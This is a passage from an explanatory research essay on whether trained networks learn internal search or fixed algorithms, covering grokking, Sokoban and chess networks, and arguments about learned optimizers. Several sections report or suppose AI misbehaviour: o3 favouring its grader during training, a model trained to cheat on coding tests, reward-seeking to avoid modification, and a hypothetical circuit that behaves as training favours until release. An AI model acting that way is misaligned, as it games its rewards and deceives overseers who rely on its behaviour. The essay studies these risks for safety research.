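|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.21 |

A second test, which pressured the model to falsify reports, showed a similar pattern. The method also detected a difference in a model that Redwood Research, a safety research group, had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one coding feature, the average gap in the grader's favor was 86 percentage points for this model, compared with 33 for the original. The validation was imperfect because a model trained to please users still showed a slight gap in the grader's favor in three of four tests.

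### Why this does not locate an objective

The experiment resembles the test of the mouse on ice. The addition network fails that test, but the late version of o3 adapted to what it had learned about the grader, so describing it as pursuing the grader's approval lets us predict behavior that we couldn't predict from a list of its usual outputs.

But a fairly simple rule could produce the same results. For quotation marks, the model would only have to recall which style the grader prefers and use it, without comparing or scoring alternatives. The honesty test involves a harder choice, and the transcript suggests that the model sometimes weighs its options in writing, but a learned rule such as "do what the grader rewards" would produce the same measured rates.

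The measure also doesn't distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that seeks reward to avoid modification and pursue something else later. Both would do what the grader rewards while under oversight. The second is the most serious case in the 2019 paper. Telling them apart would require evidence about how the model behaves without oversight or how it represents its goals.

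Højmark and colleagues cite some internal evidence from Anthropic. In Claude Fable 5, steering activations against a representation of the grader changed the model's behavior and lowered its reward in training, but this does not show that the model uses the representation to rank possible actions. The o3 results come from a single training run, and the researchers had to assume that the added documents changed only the targeted beliefs.

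### The limits of current tools

Finding an internal objective would require tools that can follow long computations in large models. Lindsey and colleagues study a simplified replacement for the model, then check their conclusions on the original. They estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that even then it captures only a small part of the computation. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may have improvised, or the replacement may have lacked the relevant features.

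In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a gap between what models can do and what researchers know about how they do it. They consider it unclear whether current methods are good enough to deal with serious failures that behavioral tests miss, such as a model that behaves well only while it is being evaluated. They also list false confidence from partial understanding among the field's risks. Researchers who found the chess network's look-ahead circuit could easily develop such confidence if they didn't know that later layers can override it.

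The planning studies also cover models that are fairly weak by the standards of late 2026. Gemma-2-2B has about 2 billion parameters, and the largest Qwen-3 model whose features Hanna and Ameisen examined has 14 billion. Planning became more common with size in their experiments, so the lack of long plans in these models is weak evidence about what the strongest current models do within a forward pass.

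## Whether fixed algorithms and search form a continuum

The addition circuit calculates its answer, while a program that tries candidate sums one by one searches for it. The regression, Sokoban and chess networks are harder to classify. Solving one small problem with several methods that each leave a different share of the work for run time helps show whether such cases form a continuum.

### One grid, six methods

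Four of the 25 squares in the grid below are walls, marked #, which leave a single gap at the bottom. An agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach a goal in the top right corner. Each number is a square's distance from the goal in moves.

```
12  11   #   1   0
11  10   #   2   1
10   9   #   3   2
 9   8   #   4   3
 8   7   6   5   4
```

The shortest routes take 12 moves. The first method stores one move for each of the 20 squares other than the goal. The agent looks up one entry per move, so the trip takes 12 look-ups, which hardly anyone would call a search.

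The second method stores the distances instead. At each square, the agent looks up the distances for the open neighboring squares and steps to the one with the lowest. The trip takes 32 to 34 look-ups, depending on how the agent breaks ties. Someone worked out the distances before the agent set off, so comparing them only retrieves an earlier result. But people could begin to disagree here about whether the agent is searching, because it chooses each step by comparing the scores of several options.

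The third method computes the distances at run time. The goal starts at zero and every other square starts at infinity. In each round, every open square except the goal takes the lowest number among its neighbors and adds one:

$$D_{k+1}(s) = 1 + \min_{s' \text{ next to } s} D_k(s')$$

After $k$ rounds, every square within $k$ moves of the goal has the correct number. The start gets its number in round 12, after $12 \times 20 = 240$ updates, and the agent then steps to the neighbor with the lowest number, as before. If the procedure stopped after six rounds, the right half and the gap would have their numbers, but the left half would have none. A network with a fixed number of layers could fail in the same way on distant goals.

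Storing a single distance shortens this process. If the gap starts with its correct value of 6, no square is more than six moves from a known number, so six rounds are enough for the whole grid.

Spreading distances is the most disputable case of search. Each square follows one fixed rule, and the procedure never represents a complete route, but it closely resembles breadth-first search, which visits squares in order of their distance from the start. Breadth-first search visits all 21 open squares here because the goal is the furthest square. The most literal search would list every route that never visits a square twice and compare their lengths. There are 256 such routes, and 25 of them have the minimum length.

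| Method | Stored in advance | Work for one trip | Search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of moves | 20 moves | 12 look-ups | No |
| Table of distances | 21 distances | 32–34 look-ups | Only if scoring stored options is enough |
| Spreading, with the gap's distance stored | 1 distance | 114 updates, then 32–34 look-ups | Disputed |
| Spreading from the goal | Nothing | 240 updates, then 32–34 look-ups | Disputed |
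| Breadth-first search | Nothing | 21 squares visited | Yes, for most people |
| Listing all routes | Nothing | 256 routes compared | Yes |

The last four methods also need a map of the walls as input. The amount of computation at run time doesn't rise steadily down the table, because breadth-first search does less unnecessary work than spreading. Taking longer also doesn't by itself make a method more of a search.

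A table of moves grows quickly as it covers more problems. It needs $21 \times 20 = 420$ entries to cover every start and goal on this map. Covering every possible arrangement of walls as well would take $600 \times 2^{23}$ entries, or about five billion, while the rule for spreading distances would still be one line long.

### Direct and amortized optimization

Researchers call it amortization when a system optimizes in advance so that a smaller computation can replace optimization at run time. The initial computation is then spread over many uses. For example, computing the grid's distances takes 240 updates, or 2.4 per trip over 100 trips.

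Beren Millidge applied this idea to trained networks in Conjecture's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post written at an AI safety company. A direct optimizer works out the best response to each situation when the situation arises. An amortized optimizer learns from a dataset of situations and good solutions, then applies what it learned:

$$\text{direct:}\quad a = \arg\max_{a'} U(s,a')$$

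$$\text{amortized:}\quad a = f_{\hat\phi}(s), \qquad \hat\phi = \arg\min_\phi\, \mathbb{E}_{(s,a^*)\sim D}\big[\ell(f_\phi(s),a^*)\big]$$

Here $D$ is the dataset, $f_\phi$ is a network with weights $\phi$, and $\ell$ measures how far the network's output is from the known solution $a^*$. The amortized system also involves an optimization, but it takes place during training.

Millidge expects direct and amortized optimizers to differ in safety, because a direct optimizer with enough computing time can arrive at behavior unlike anything it has done before, while an amortized optimizer can depart from its training data only as far as its network generalizes. Many systems combine both. In AlphaGo, a learned policy suggests promising moves, and a learned value estimate means the tree search doesn't have to follow every line to the end of the game.

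The summary post *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"* treats direct and amortized optimization as ends of a spectrum. A commenter on the post asked how a direct optimizer differs from a mesa-optimizer, since the 2019 definition by Hubinger and colleagues also describes a system that uses an objective to choose its outputs when it runs. The two seem to differ little except in origin. Programmers can write a direct optimizer by hand, while training produces a mesa-optimizer. Millidge makes much the same point in a postscript, describing the question about mesa-optimizers as whether amortized optimization creates direct optimizers inside the network.

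The word "amortized" therefore describes how a system was produced without specifying what it does at run time. As another commenter pointed out, a network could learn a standard search algorithm from data. Millidge thought this unlikely to go far within one forward pass, because tree search needs repetition and branching that a fixed stack of layers does not support well. Someone replying to the Conjecture post called this too confident, arguing that nobody knows what architecture a direct optimizer requires. The obstacle is smaller for the Sokoban network because it is recurrent.

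### How much search training can replace

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured the trade-off between training and run-time search in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero, a method that uses tree search to improve a network's choices and trains the network on the results. Selected networks then played Hex while searching 1 to 512 positions per move.

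On a 9 × 9 board, ten times more training compute replaced about 15 times as much run-time compute at the same playing strength. Since $\log_{10} 15 \approx 1.18$, the relation is roughly

$$C_{\text{run}} \propto C_{\text{train}}^{-1.18}$$

so 100 times more training would save a factor of about 225 at run time. The exchange continued until the search examined only one position. Jones had thought of run-time compute as much cheaper than training compute, and was surprised that one could replace the other so easily. The explanation Jones settled on is that a run-time search has to deal with only one position, while training has to prepare for all of them. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes similar gains from training compute in Connect Four and Pentago, but cites only Jones for the exchange with run-time compute.

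Hex on a small board is easy enough for the best networks to play perfectly, but in chess, replacing search with training falls short of perfect play. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used the chess engine Stockfish 16 to rate 15.3 billion moves at 50 milliseconds each, which would have taken about 24 years on a single processor. They then trained transformers to predict the ratings. To play, a network rates each legal move and picks the one with the highest rating, much as the agent on the grid compares stored distances.

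The largest network, with 270 million parameters, had a tournament rating of 2299, while Stockfish had 2711 with the same 50 milliseconds per move. A gap of 412 points corresponds to an expected score of about 8.5 percent for the network against Stockfish. Doubling the network's size from 136 million parameters had added only 40 points. Ruoss and colleagues also varied the number of layers with the number of parameters fixed, since extra layers might let a network run more steps of an internal search. Puzzle accuracy rose from 79.5 percent with 8 layers to 81.3 percent with 16, then fell back to 79.5 percent with 32.

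They tested two other systems at three stages that resemble the methods on the grid. A policy network outputs a move directly, a value network scores the positions that follow each move so that they can be compared, and a tree search examines positions further ahead.

| System | Policy network | Value network | 400 steps of tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

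Both systems improve at each stage, but most of the gain comes from the tree search.

The transformers also had a weakness that their ratings don't reflect. The training data gave every position with a forced checkmate the same value, 100 percent, however many moves the checkmate would take. Several winning moves could therefore tie, and the network might switch between plans without finishing any of them. Ruoss and colleagues had to let Stockfish choose the move in such cases. An agent on the grid would wander for the same reason if its table recorded only that the goal was reachable. A search that kept its chosen line from move to move would not have this problem.

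Later results confirm that a single forward pass becomes less reliable as problems get deeper. Miłosz and colleagues tested a stronger Leela network on positions with a forced checkmate. Without search, it solved 99.9 percent of checkmates in one move, 92.6 percent in three and 58.0 percent in five. Longer solutions give the network more chances to make a mistake, but that explains only part of the decline. After the right first move, a checkmate in five becomes a checkmate in four, and the network solves 77.2 percent of those. Its 58.0 percent success rate on checkmates in five therefore implies, by a rough calculation, that it finds the right first move about 75 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent for checkmates in two.

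Run-time search has diminishing returns too. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a network that scored 1,658 points without search and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. The last tenfold increase in search, from 10,000 to 100,000, added only 137 points. A much smaller network, trained to imitate the first, reached 2,873 with 100,000 searches, less than the larger network reached with 10,000.

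These measurements show that training and search can substitute for each other over a wide range, which supports the idea of a continuum. But they measure only playing strength, and two equally strong systems can choose their moves in quite different ways.

### The case for a continuum

Vendrov's scale of search-like programs runs from depth-first search, which tries many options, to a thermostat, which maps its input straight to an action. Better knowledge moves a program toward the thermostat end. A perfectly efficient search would never consider a bad option, so nobody could tell it apart from a controller that does the right thing. On the grid, an agent with exact distances is close to this limit.

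Some procedures that look like optimization also rank low on Vendrov's scale. A network that took five steps of gradient descent in a billion-dimensional space would not be very search-like, because most of the useful work would be in setting up the starting point and the error signal. The same reasoning applies to the regression transformer, which has only a handful of layers, though its search space is much smaller.

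Stored results can speed up a search without replacing it. johnswentworth describes saving the solutions to common subproblems as a standard way to make a general search faster. Many such shortcuts depend more on the surroundings than on the goal. For example, any trip between the two halves of the grid has to pass through the gap, so a planner could store each square's distance from the gap and add two of those distances to get the length of the trip. The 20 stored distances cover 240 of the 420 combinations of start and goal. Such a planner uses both a table and calculation, and there is no obvious point at which storing more numbers would turn it into something else.

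*Selection vs Control* considers placing systems on a scale from selection to control by how hard it is to evaluate an option. As evaluation gets harder, a system can check fewer options, until it has to commit to one without checking any and becomes a pure controller. But this scale misplaces some systems. A thermostat with perfect information about the temperature is still a controller, and a chess program still searches even though it can only estimate how good a move is. The post leaves the question open, and suggests that selection and control may be two ways of analyzing a system more than two types of system.

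### The case for a difference in kind

Suppose someone closes the gap at the bottom of the grid and opens one at the top. The shortest route is now four moves to the right. An agent with stored moves still goes down the left side and runs into the wall. An agent with stored distances goes to the same place, then steps back and forth between squares marked 7 and 8. Spreading distances from the goal finds the new route in four rounds.

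Fixed algorithms, like search, can find new solutions at run time. The addition circuit gives correct sums for pairs that were not in its training data, and the maze network DT-Net solves new mazes with something close to dead-end filling. Finding new solutions therefore does not distinguish search from a fixed algorithm, though it does distinguish both from a table of stored answers.

An exchangeable objective is a better candidate. The rule for spreading distances adds 1 for each move because it looks for the shortest route. Replacing the 1 with a cost for each square gives

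$$D_{k+1}(s) = \min_{s' \text{ next to } s}\big[c(s') + D_k(s')\big]$$

and the same procedure now finds the cheapest route, given enough rounds. With a high cost for squares beside a wall, for instance, the agent will avoid them where it can. Neither table has a term like $c$ that someone could change, and dead-end filling has none either.

Real systems can be retargetable to different degrees. A chess program's tree search could look for moves that keep as many pawns as possible on the board, but an evaluation function trained to predict wins would help little. The more a planner relies on results worked out for one objective, the more its performance drops when someone changes the objective. Amortization can therefore reduce the computation a search needs while making it less retargetable.

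A trained network can also have a replaceable target without showing much sign of search. The maze network that Mini and colleagues studied may not compare routes at all, but changing one activation out of 32,768 often sent the mouse toward a different part of the maze. The edit worked better for some places than for others, and moving the cheese itself worked better than the edit.

*Searching for Goals* reports a similar result for an agent with about five million weights that plays Craftax, a game of gathering resources, making tools and fighting monsters. Probes found no more information about goals in the agent's activations than in the raw description of the game. The researchers then trained copies of the agent on other rewards, such as one only for killing cows, and transferred the weights that changed most into the original agent. Transferring between 500 and 50,000 weights was enough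 for the original agent to match the retrained copy on the new reward.

The evidence suggests that each goal has its own set of weights, with no common place to insert an arbitrary goal, even though this looks like retargeting. The researchers think they were probably strengthening learned reactions. They describe the agent as having partly retargetable reflexes and no retargetable long-term reasoning, but they call some of the evidence inconclusive.

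### Where the four networks fall

The table applies the checklist for search to the four main examples. "Not shown" means that the experiments leave the question open.

| Question | Addition circuit | Regression transformer | Sokoban network | Chess network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it represent candidates? | Only as stored output patterns | Yes, as a fit that changes from layer to layer | Yes, as parts of routes | Yes, as future moves, sometimes from rival lines |
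| Does it evaluate them? | It scores them after finding the sum | Yes, by their error on the examples | Partly, since walls and targets change a route's strength | It scores first moves, but evaluation of whole lines is not shown |
| Do the evaluations affect later steps? | No | Yes, if it runs gradient descent | Yes, a dead end weakens and another route grows | Not shown |
| Is the objective separable and retargetable? | No | No, squared error is fixed in the weights | Only the destinations, which come from the board | Not shown |

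The first three items build on one another, because a system can't evaluate candidates it doesn't represent, and evaluations can't affect later steps if there are none. They form a rough scale, with the addition circuit at the bottom and the regression and Sokoban networks near the top. The chess network's place on it is uncertain.

Retargetability doesn't follow the same order. The regression transformer probably uses feedback but has a fixed objective, while the maze network has a partly replaceable target but may not compare anything. Placing both on a single scale from "fixed algorithm" to "search" would mean ranking one above the other, and there is no good reason for either order.

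The amount of work a network does at run time is separate from how far it compares alternatives and whether its objective can be replaced. DT-Net can run for 3,000 rounds without comparing two routes, while the agent with stored distances compares its options at every step and does very little work. The trade-off Jones measured concerns the amount of run-time work, so it isn't evidence about the other two properties.

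At least three scales therefore describe these systems better than one: how much of their work they do at run time, how far they compare alternatives, and how easily someone can replace their objective. Each is mostly a matter of degree, though it is still possible to draw a sharp line for a particular purpose. For example, someone who wants to redirect a network by editing its goal needs to know whether it has a separate goal to edit, but not how many options it compares.

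The scales could still be linked in more capable systems. If good planners reuse one search process to solve their subproblems, as johnswentworth expects, that process has to accept many different targets, so strong search and retargetability would tend to appear together. The networks studied so far are too small and specialized to test this.

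## Whether pressure for compact algorithms also favors learned optimizers

Training on modular addition can replace thousands of stored answers with one short rule. A search program is also a short way to produce good behavior in many situations, so the same pressure for compactness might turn other networks into learned optimizers. Hubinger and colleagues made a similar argument in 2019, before anyone had reported grokking. They also argued that varied tasks favor search, and offered both arguments as hypotheses about systems more advanced than those of the time.

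### The compression argument

Some tasks require complicated behavior, but training tends to favor simple networks. Designers can strengthen this tendency by penalizing large weights or making parts of a network share weights. A simple network can still produce complicated behavior by running a search program, which can be short because it specifies only how to find the behavior.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that trains on a single long maze and has to output the path through it. The network could store a list of every turn, which takes about $T$ bits if the path passes $T$ junctions with two exits each. A program that finds a path through any maze has the same length however long the maze is. If that program takes 2,000 bits and the path has 5,000 junctions, the program is shorter than the stored list. A strong enough preference for short descriptions could therefore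 produce a network that solves all mazes, although it trained on only one.

The short program doesn't have to be a search, though. Dead-end filling also has a short description, and it solves any loop-free maze. DT-Net, which was trained on many small mazes, learned something close to it. The compression argument favors search only where search is the shortest procedure that works. Search is longer for modular addition, because trying candidate sums takes a loop and a test, while adding directly takes one line.

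Search has the advantage when a good answer is easy to define but hard to construct. Checkmate can be defined in a sentence or two, but nobody knows a short rule that gives the best move in every chess position. Hubinger and colleagues use chess, Go and shogi as examples because a tree search guided by heuristics plays well in all of their positions. By contrast, they expect a classifier trained on random noise to gain nothing from compression, because the noise has no structure for a rule or a search to use.

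### The variety argument

The second argument measures optimization in bits, each of which halves the remaining possibilities. Training can supply these bits in advance by tuning the network's responses, or the network can supply them at run time by selecting an action. Tuning has to cover every situation the network might meet, while a search at run time has to handle only the current one.

Hubinger and colleagues turn this into a small model. An environment has $N$ instances, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training has $P$ bits to spend. It spends $f(x)$ of them on building a search that does $x$ bits of optimization at run time, and spreads the rest over the $N$ instances. The best amount of search is

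$$x^* = \arg\max_x\; \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

The paper leaves $f$ open. Suppose $f(x) = x^2$, so that each additional bit of search costs more than the one before. Setting the derivative to zero gives $1 - 2x/N = 0$, or $x = N/2$. Training can't spend more than $P$, so $x$ also can't exceed $\sqrt{P}$. For $P = 10{,}000$, the model gives these results:

| Instances $N$ | Bits from search | Bits from tuning, per instance | Total per instance |
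|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 9,999.75 | 10,000.25 |
| 10 | 5 | 997.5 | 1,002.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 |
| 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Search contributes more than tuning when there are more than about 115 instances. At 200 instances, the whole budget goes into building the search, and adding variety beyond that changes nothing.

A different $f$ can make the change abrupt. Suppose a search does nothing useful until enough machinery is in place, so that any search at all takes $F + x^2$ bits. Search is then worthwhile only if $N$ is greater than $2\sqrt{F}$. With $F = 2{,}500$, the threshold is 100 instances, where the best amount of search jumps from zero to 50 bits. The model therefore doesn't determine whether learned optimizers would appear gradually or suddenly.

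### One rule for many cases

Modular addition violates the assumption that every instance needs its own policy. If each of the 12,769 pairs counted as an instance, the model would allocate the entire budget of 10,000 bits to search. But a single rule covers all the pairs, so any bits that training puts into that rule help with every pair. $N$ is therefore effectively 1, and the model allocates half a bit to search. The allocation depends on how many different policies a task requires, which can be few even when the task has a huge number of inputs.

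The model also has no term for a general procedure that doesn't search. It treats the amount of training needed to build a search as independent of $N$, because optimization is a general algorithm that looks much the same in any environment. The same is true of dead-end filling, which training could build once and the network could then use in every maze without loops. The variety argument is therefore most convincing for tasks where no such procedure exists or gradient descent can't find one.

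### From grokking to a planner

*Mesa-Optimizers via Grokking* applies the compression argument to training, using the example of a hypothetical AI that learns to predict the night sky over ten thousand star systems. The AI first memorizes each system's history. It later replaces the memorized curves with epicycles, which describe planetary motion as circles moving on circles, and then replaces the epicycles with Kepler's laws. Each replacement makes the AI simpler, and eventually it can also predict the skies of systems it has never seen.

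The post then considers a reinforcement learning agent that has memorized a complicated optimal policy. Suppose a circuit forms that plans, but finds the right action only in a limited set of circumstances $C$. Letting it take over there makes the network simpler if

$$K(\text{policy in } C) > K(\text{optimizer}) + K(C)$$

where $K$ stands for complexity. If the memorized responses take 5,000 bits, the planning circuit 3,000 and the description of the circumstances 500, the change saves 1,500 bits. Extending the circuit to further circumstances is cheaper still, because the network already contains it and only has to specify where else to use it.

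Training would select this circuit only for matching the memorized policy, so its preferences about anything else could be arbitrary. The post also suggests that a circuit much more capable than the one it replaced might have spare capacity, and might use it to work out how training selects it and behave as training favors until the developers release the system. The case for such a large jump in capability rests on an analogy with humans, who went from small tribes to a technological civilization very quickly once they could accumulate knowledge through culture. The analogy is about what a planner could achieve once it existed, and gives little reason to think that gradient descent would build one.

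LawrenceC, the commenter who denied that grokking supplies such a mechanism, still accepted that regularization, including the implicit kind that comes from randomness in training, favors simple general solutions once there is enough data. LawrenceC also pointed out that nearly all the other accounts in which an optimizer is simpler than a memorizer seem to predate the analysis of the addition circuit, so people already found the idea plausible without any evidence from grokking.

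Grokking supports one step of the argument. It shows that training can replace a large store of answers with a compact general solution, even when the network already fits its training data. It doesn't establish whether that solution is a search. In the astronomy example, Kepler's laws are formulas that an AI can use to calculate where a planet will be without comparing possible positions. An optimizer appears only in the reinforcement learning example, where the post compares it with a memorized policy, the weakest competitor, and doesn't address whether a direct rule would be simpler than both.

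Hubinger and colleagues raise another difficulty, which they call reachability. Gradient descent makes small changes that each improve the network, or at least do little harm, so it may never find a good algorithm if partial versions of it are useless. The grokking account of a gradual takeover starts with a working optimizer and doesn't explain how that optimizer forms. The Sokoban network makes this difficulty seem somewhat less serious, because its kind of planning could plausibly be useful even when incomplete. For example, planning a route of just two or three squares may be enough to prevent a bad push.

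### What search costs

In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Vendrov objects that the compression argument ignores running time. The shortest program for a task can be extremely slow. Bogosort, for example, sorts a list by shuffling it at random until it is in order. Vendrov thinks this is probably the shortest sorting procedure. For ten different items, it takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average, while merge sort, a standard method with a longer description, never needs more than 25 comparisons.

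Human programmers often prefer short programs to save their own time. Gradient descent instead adjusts a network's weights to perform as well as possible within a fixed number of steps and a fixed amount of memory. Any layers and memory that the network uses to evaluate options are unavailable for running a better direct policy. Vendrov concludes that gradient descent is much less likely to produce search than people commonly believe, and that a loose collection of heuristics is a likely alternative. He makes an exception for tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as randomized mazes.

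He also doubts that gradient descent favors short descriptions, since weight decay favors small weights instead. Another commenter thought the two preferences might be nearly equivalent. On that view, networks with fewer independent features occupy broader regions of low loss, and a penalty on large weights pushes training toward such networks. In the grokking experiments of DeMoss and colleagues, measured complexity fell as the regularized networks generalized, but the experiments used only small arithmetic tasks.

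Hubinger and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection. They expected a penalty on description length to favor learned optimizers, and a penalty on running time to work against them by leading training to prepare more heuristics in advance. Training with a fixed architecture applies no such time penalty, because an ordinary forward pass takes the same time whether or not the network searches. But search still uses capacity that the network could use for other methods, and how much it gives up depends on the task. In modular addition, a network that tried all 113 candidates in parallel would need machinery for each of them, while the direct method gets every answer right without it. Search also takes a lot of capacity in chess, but the known direct methods are far from perfect.

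Wentworth answered that a search can take much less computation than trying options blindly. One way to guide it is relaxation, which means solving an easier version of a problem by ignoring some of its constraints. In the walled grid from the comparison of route-finding methods, the start is 12 moves from the goal, but only 4 if we ignore the walls. Such an estimate takes almost no work and is never too high. A\* uses estimates like this to decide which squares to examine first. They help little on that grid, where the only gap is far from the direct line, but a planner can calculate them for any new map without having trained on it.

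His other argument was that search is recursive, because a planner can reuse one routine for all its subproblems. Vendrov found the point about relaxation strong and moved substantially toward expecting algorithms like A\* inside trained networks. He thought the argument about recursion applied only to recurrent networks, which excludes standard transformers, and he still rejected the compression argument for current training methods. The best evidence of learned planning comes from a recurrent network. A language model that writes out its reasoning also reuses the same weights many times, so this restriction may matter less for such models than for a single forward pass.

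### Minimal circuits

The dispute about running time can be stated more exactly in terms of Boolean circuits, which compute an output from zeros and ones using simple gates such as "and", "or" and "not". A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the longest chain of gates from input to output. Hubinger and colleagues conjecture, in what they call a speculative claim, that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit that solves a problem can be a learned optimizer. The intuition is that a search uses gates on options it then rejects, so a circuit with no spare gates would compute the answer directly.

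This conjecture is open to doubt. A table of moves for every arrangement of walls on the 5 × 5 grid would need about five billion entries. Spreading distances from the goal takes at most 600 updates (24 rounds of 25) for any arrangement, and a circuit that did this would be vastly smaller than the table. To defend the conjecture, someone would have to show either that a still smaller circuit finds the moves some other way, or that spreading distances isn't a search.

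In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, Hubinger argued that if search is the most efficient way to solve some task, then one can construct a task whose minimal circuit is deceptive, meaning that it only appears to pursue the intended objective. Vendrov considered this mostly separate from his own objection, which concerned what usually happens in training rather than whether a penalty on computation could rule out deception. Hubinger also used a broader definition of search. Their main disagreement is about the premise, because Vendrov doubts that search is the most efficient method for current tasks and architectures. Gradient descent is not a method for finding minimal circuits, so even a proof that minimal circuits are not deceptive would not show that ordinary training avoids learned optimizers.

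### Which tasks produced which algorithms

The trained networks provide a rough test of these arguments:

| Network | What differs between cases | Short direct method | What researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition transformer | The two numbers | Yes | Direct calculation |
| DT-Net | The maze | Yes, if there are no loops | Something close to dead-end filling |
| Regression transformers | The formula to fit | An exact formula, but with a matrix inverse | Step-by-step improvement of a fit |
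| Sokoban network | The level | None known | Routes that grow, compete and retreat from dead ends |
| Chess network | The position | None known | Look-ahead, with no clear comparison of whole lines |

The networks learned a short direct method, or something near it, when the task had one, and procedures closer to search when it did not. This fits the variety argument if $N$ counts the policies that a task requires. It also fits the weaker form of the compression argument, that training favors whichever general procedure can be represented most compactly. The modular addition result counts against any claim that pressure for compact solutions favors search in itself, because that pressure was strong there and produced no search.

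DT-Net is especially informative because it solves mazes, which Hubinger and colleagues use to illustrate their compression argument and Vendrov, when randomized, lists among the exceptions. Both arguments allow for search in this task, but DT-Net learned a shortcut that worked because its training mazes had no loops. A task that seems to require search can have a regularity that makes search unnecessary.

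The Sokoban network has several of the features that Hubinger and colleagues predicted in 2019 would favor learned optimizers, so it is hard to say which of them was responsible. It trained on 900,000 different levels. It uses the same kernels at every square and in every round, and Hubinger and colleagues list weight sharing among the sources of simplicity bias. It also carries a memory from step to step, which they expected to favor learned optimizers by giving a network more time to finish its computations. The addition transformer has no such memory, and it learned from correct answers instead of rewards. A cleaner test would be to train identical recurrent networks on different numbers of levels and find the number at which planning circuits appear. Varying the strength of weight decay in the same networks would test the compression argument separately.

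Hubinger and colleagues suggested that building a search into a system might reduce the benefit of learning one, because the network has less left to do. Leela's network learned some look-ahead even though Leela has a built-in tree search. But its developers trained the network to match the results of that search, which directly favored anticipating future moves.

### Varied training and reward-seeking

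*Physics of RL*, a more recent post, applies similar reasoning to reinforcement learning in language models. It uses toy models of this training to study when a language model will come to reason about how to earn reward, instead of learning separately what works in each environment. It assumes that the model can reach full reward either way, so the outcome depends on which approach works better at first, which improves faster, and how much of the improvement carries over to other environments.

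If reasoning about reward starts with an advantage and carries over at least as well as the separate skills, then adding environments makes it more likely to win. Each environment strengthens the same habit, while a skill specific to one environment gets less help from the others. The post's simulations suggest that even a habit that is rare at first can win if the training is varied enough. On logarithmic scales the boundary is roughly a straight line, which means that

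$$N_{\text{crit}} \approx c\,p^{-k}$$

where $p$ is the initial probability of reasoning about reward, $N_{\text{crit}}$ is the number of environments at which it takes over, and $c$ and $k$ are positive constants. If $k$ were 1, a habit half as common would need twice as many environments.

The logic resembles the 2019 variety argument, since in both, something general gains an advantage because training can use it everywhere. It also has the same gap. A commenter observed that arithmetic probably generalizes well across environments too, and it isn't reward-seeking. The post describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic, including the assumption that getting better at a task without thinking about reward doesn't help a model that does think about reward.

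In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues at the safety laboratory Apollo Research and at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduce a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. They tested it on several models and training setups. Most arguments about these pressures have so far been qualitative, and the researchers intend their measurements as a common way to compare and test those arguments. Such measurements might help settle whether varied training favors reward-seeking.

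Evidence from full training runs is mixed. Højmark and colleagues found that o3 sided more with its grader as training went on. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate this with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. Neither study isolates the effect of training variety, because the two models also differ in many other ways.

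Even clear evidence that varied training favors reward-seeking would be of little use in determining whether it favors internal search, because a model can seek reward by following a fixed rule, and a planner could pursue a goal unrelated to reward. Varied training may favor general habits, rules and search procedures, but the toy model of reward-seeking covers only the habits.

### Narrow services

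If task variety favors learned optimizers, developers might avoid them by keeping each system's task narrow. Hubinger and colleagues cite Eric Drexler's proposal to build many separate AI services that together offer the abilities of a generally intelligent system. They suggest this might reduce the chance of learned optimizers while remaining competitive with a single general system.

The toy model supports this only under certain conditions. Suppose a task with 1,000 instances is divided among ten services with 100 instances each. If every service gets the full training budget of 10,000 bits, the best amount of search falls from 100 bits to 50, and more of the optimization comes from tuning. If the services have to share the budget, each gets 1,000 bits and does best by spending all of it on building a search. Each search then does about 32 bits of optimization, so the services rely completely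 on search, even though it is weaker.

Sokoban also shows that a narrow subject isn't enough to make search unnecessary. A service that only solves box-pushing puzzles is very specialized, yet this task produced the clearest example of learned planning. Search would be unnecessary if a task had a short direct method, or so few different cases that tuning could cover them. Many useful services, such as scheduling deliveries or designing circuits, probably have neither property. If the single-maze argument is right, even a system trained on one case could learn a procedure that works far outside it.

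A better-supported advantage of narrow services is that they limit what a planner can plan. The Sokoban network can represent box routes on a grid but nothing about its designers. Hubinger and colleagues also describe another route to optimization, in which a network learns to reason about human planning and reuses the same machinery to make its own plans. A service that never has to model people would avoid this route. Language models are the opposite of narrow services in this respect, because they learn from an enormous variety of human-written text.

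Connecting the services could undo part of this benefit. If one service proposes plans, another predicts their results and a third picks the best, the combination searches even if each part is a fixed procedure. But the engineers would know where the candidates and scores are, because they built the connections.
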